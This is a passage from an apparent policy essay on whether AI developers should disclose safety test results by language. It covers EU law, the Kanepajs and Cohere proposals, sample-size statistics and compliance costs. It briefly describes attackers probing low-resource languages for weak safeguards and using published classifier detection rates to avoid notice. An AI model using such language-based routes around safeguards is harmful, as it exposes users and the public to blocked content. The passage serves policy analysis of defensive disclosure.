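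Kanepajs and colleagues also suggest that failing to meet basic safety standards in every language could violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds of language, and the preamble to the AI Act calls for AI to develop in line with the Charter. The argument is weak for private companies, since the Charter is addressed mainly to EU institutions and to member states when they apply EU law. It works better as a reason for the AI Office to ask about languages when it reviews a developer's documents.

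The paper does not call for a minimum score, because no benchmark yet has enough authority to justify one. It expects disclosure to come first and stricter standards later, as happened with the EU's rules on carbon emissions. That order makes sense because regulators could hardly set a fair pass mark for Hungarian or Maltese before developers had published any results in those languages.

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, written at Cohere, instead asks policymakers to encourage developers to report the languages each family of models supports and how well it performs in each. It also recommends reviewing published reports to see which languages have safety measures and which don't. According to the paper, a list of supported languages is less informative than an account of how much work went into each language and what the safety tests found. Such an account would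 also help governments run their own tests in any language a developer claims to support.

Cohere sells multilingual models, so rules like these would probably make it look good. That is a reason to check its proposals, but they would help customers no matter which developer looked best.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Attackers don't need a list of tested languages to find languages in which a model's safeguards are weak. At the prices Kanepajs and colleagues paid in 2024, sending one request in 100 languages would cost less than a dollar. Researchers have also published jailbreaks in low-resource languages for years. This weakens an objection developers could raise to publishing such a list, that attackers would start with the languages missing from it.

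But an account that sends the same dangerous request in 100 languages is easy to notice, and a published table of detection rates would help an attacker avoid being noticed. The objection is fairly strong for classifiers that block help with weapons. Developers could give those rates to regulators and auditors and publish only the names of the languages tested, or just the number if the names were too sensitive. The state laws already allow redactions that are necessary for public safety, as long as the developer describes what kind of information it removed and why.

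The same argument is weak for most other tests. For example, a person in distress who writes to Claude in Polish isn't looking for the language with the weakest safeguards, so hiding self-harm test results mainly keeps information from hospitals, schools and parents.

Kanepajs and colleagues concede that people can mix languages in so many ways that complete external testing may be infeasible, which makes their own demand for jailbreak results "across all languages" impossible to meet literally. But developers could be required to disclose which languages they tested, even if that was only English, without being required to test every language.

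Small samples are a more technical problem. If a developer tests n prompts in a language and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as this, at the usual 95% confidence level:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

A model that passes all 100 prompts in a test could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%. With 3,000 prompts, that limit falls to 0.1%. If a developer publishes 24 independent scores, each with a 95% margin of error, there is about a 71% chance that at least one true value falls outside its margin.

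Reporting a margin of error beside each score is a better remedy than pooling, and developers can also afford larger samples. At the same 2024 prices, running 3,000 prompts in each of 24 languages on one model would cost about $400, excluding pay for the people who write the prompts and check the grading.

The breakdown can still become too fine. Splitting the Opus 5 API test by language and policy area would give 112 scores, each based on about 470 graded answers if Anthropic divided them evenly. For a score near the model's overall score, the margin of error would be about 1.7 points, or more if Anthropic ran the same prompts several times. That is precise enough to reveal a serious failure in an area such as drugs in Korean, but not to rank the seven languages in every policy area. Anthropic could publish all seven language scores and add a score for a single policy area only where it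 stands out.

A rule could also produce what Kanepajs and colleagues call "checkbox compliance". A developer might run 20 machine-translated prompts in each of 24 languages just to fill in a form, then list all 24 so that its coverage looks excellent. A regulator could guard against this by also requiring the details that Onuoha and colleagues recommend: the size, origin and verification status of the data in each language.
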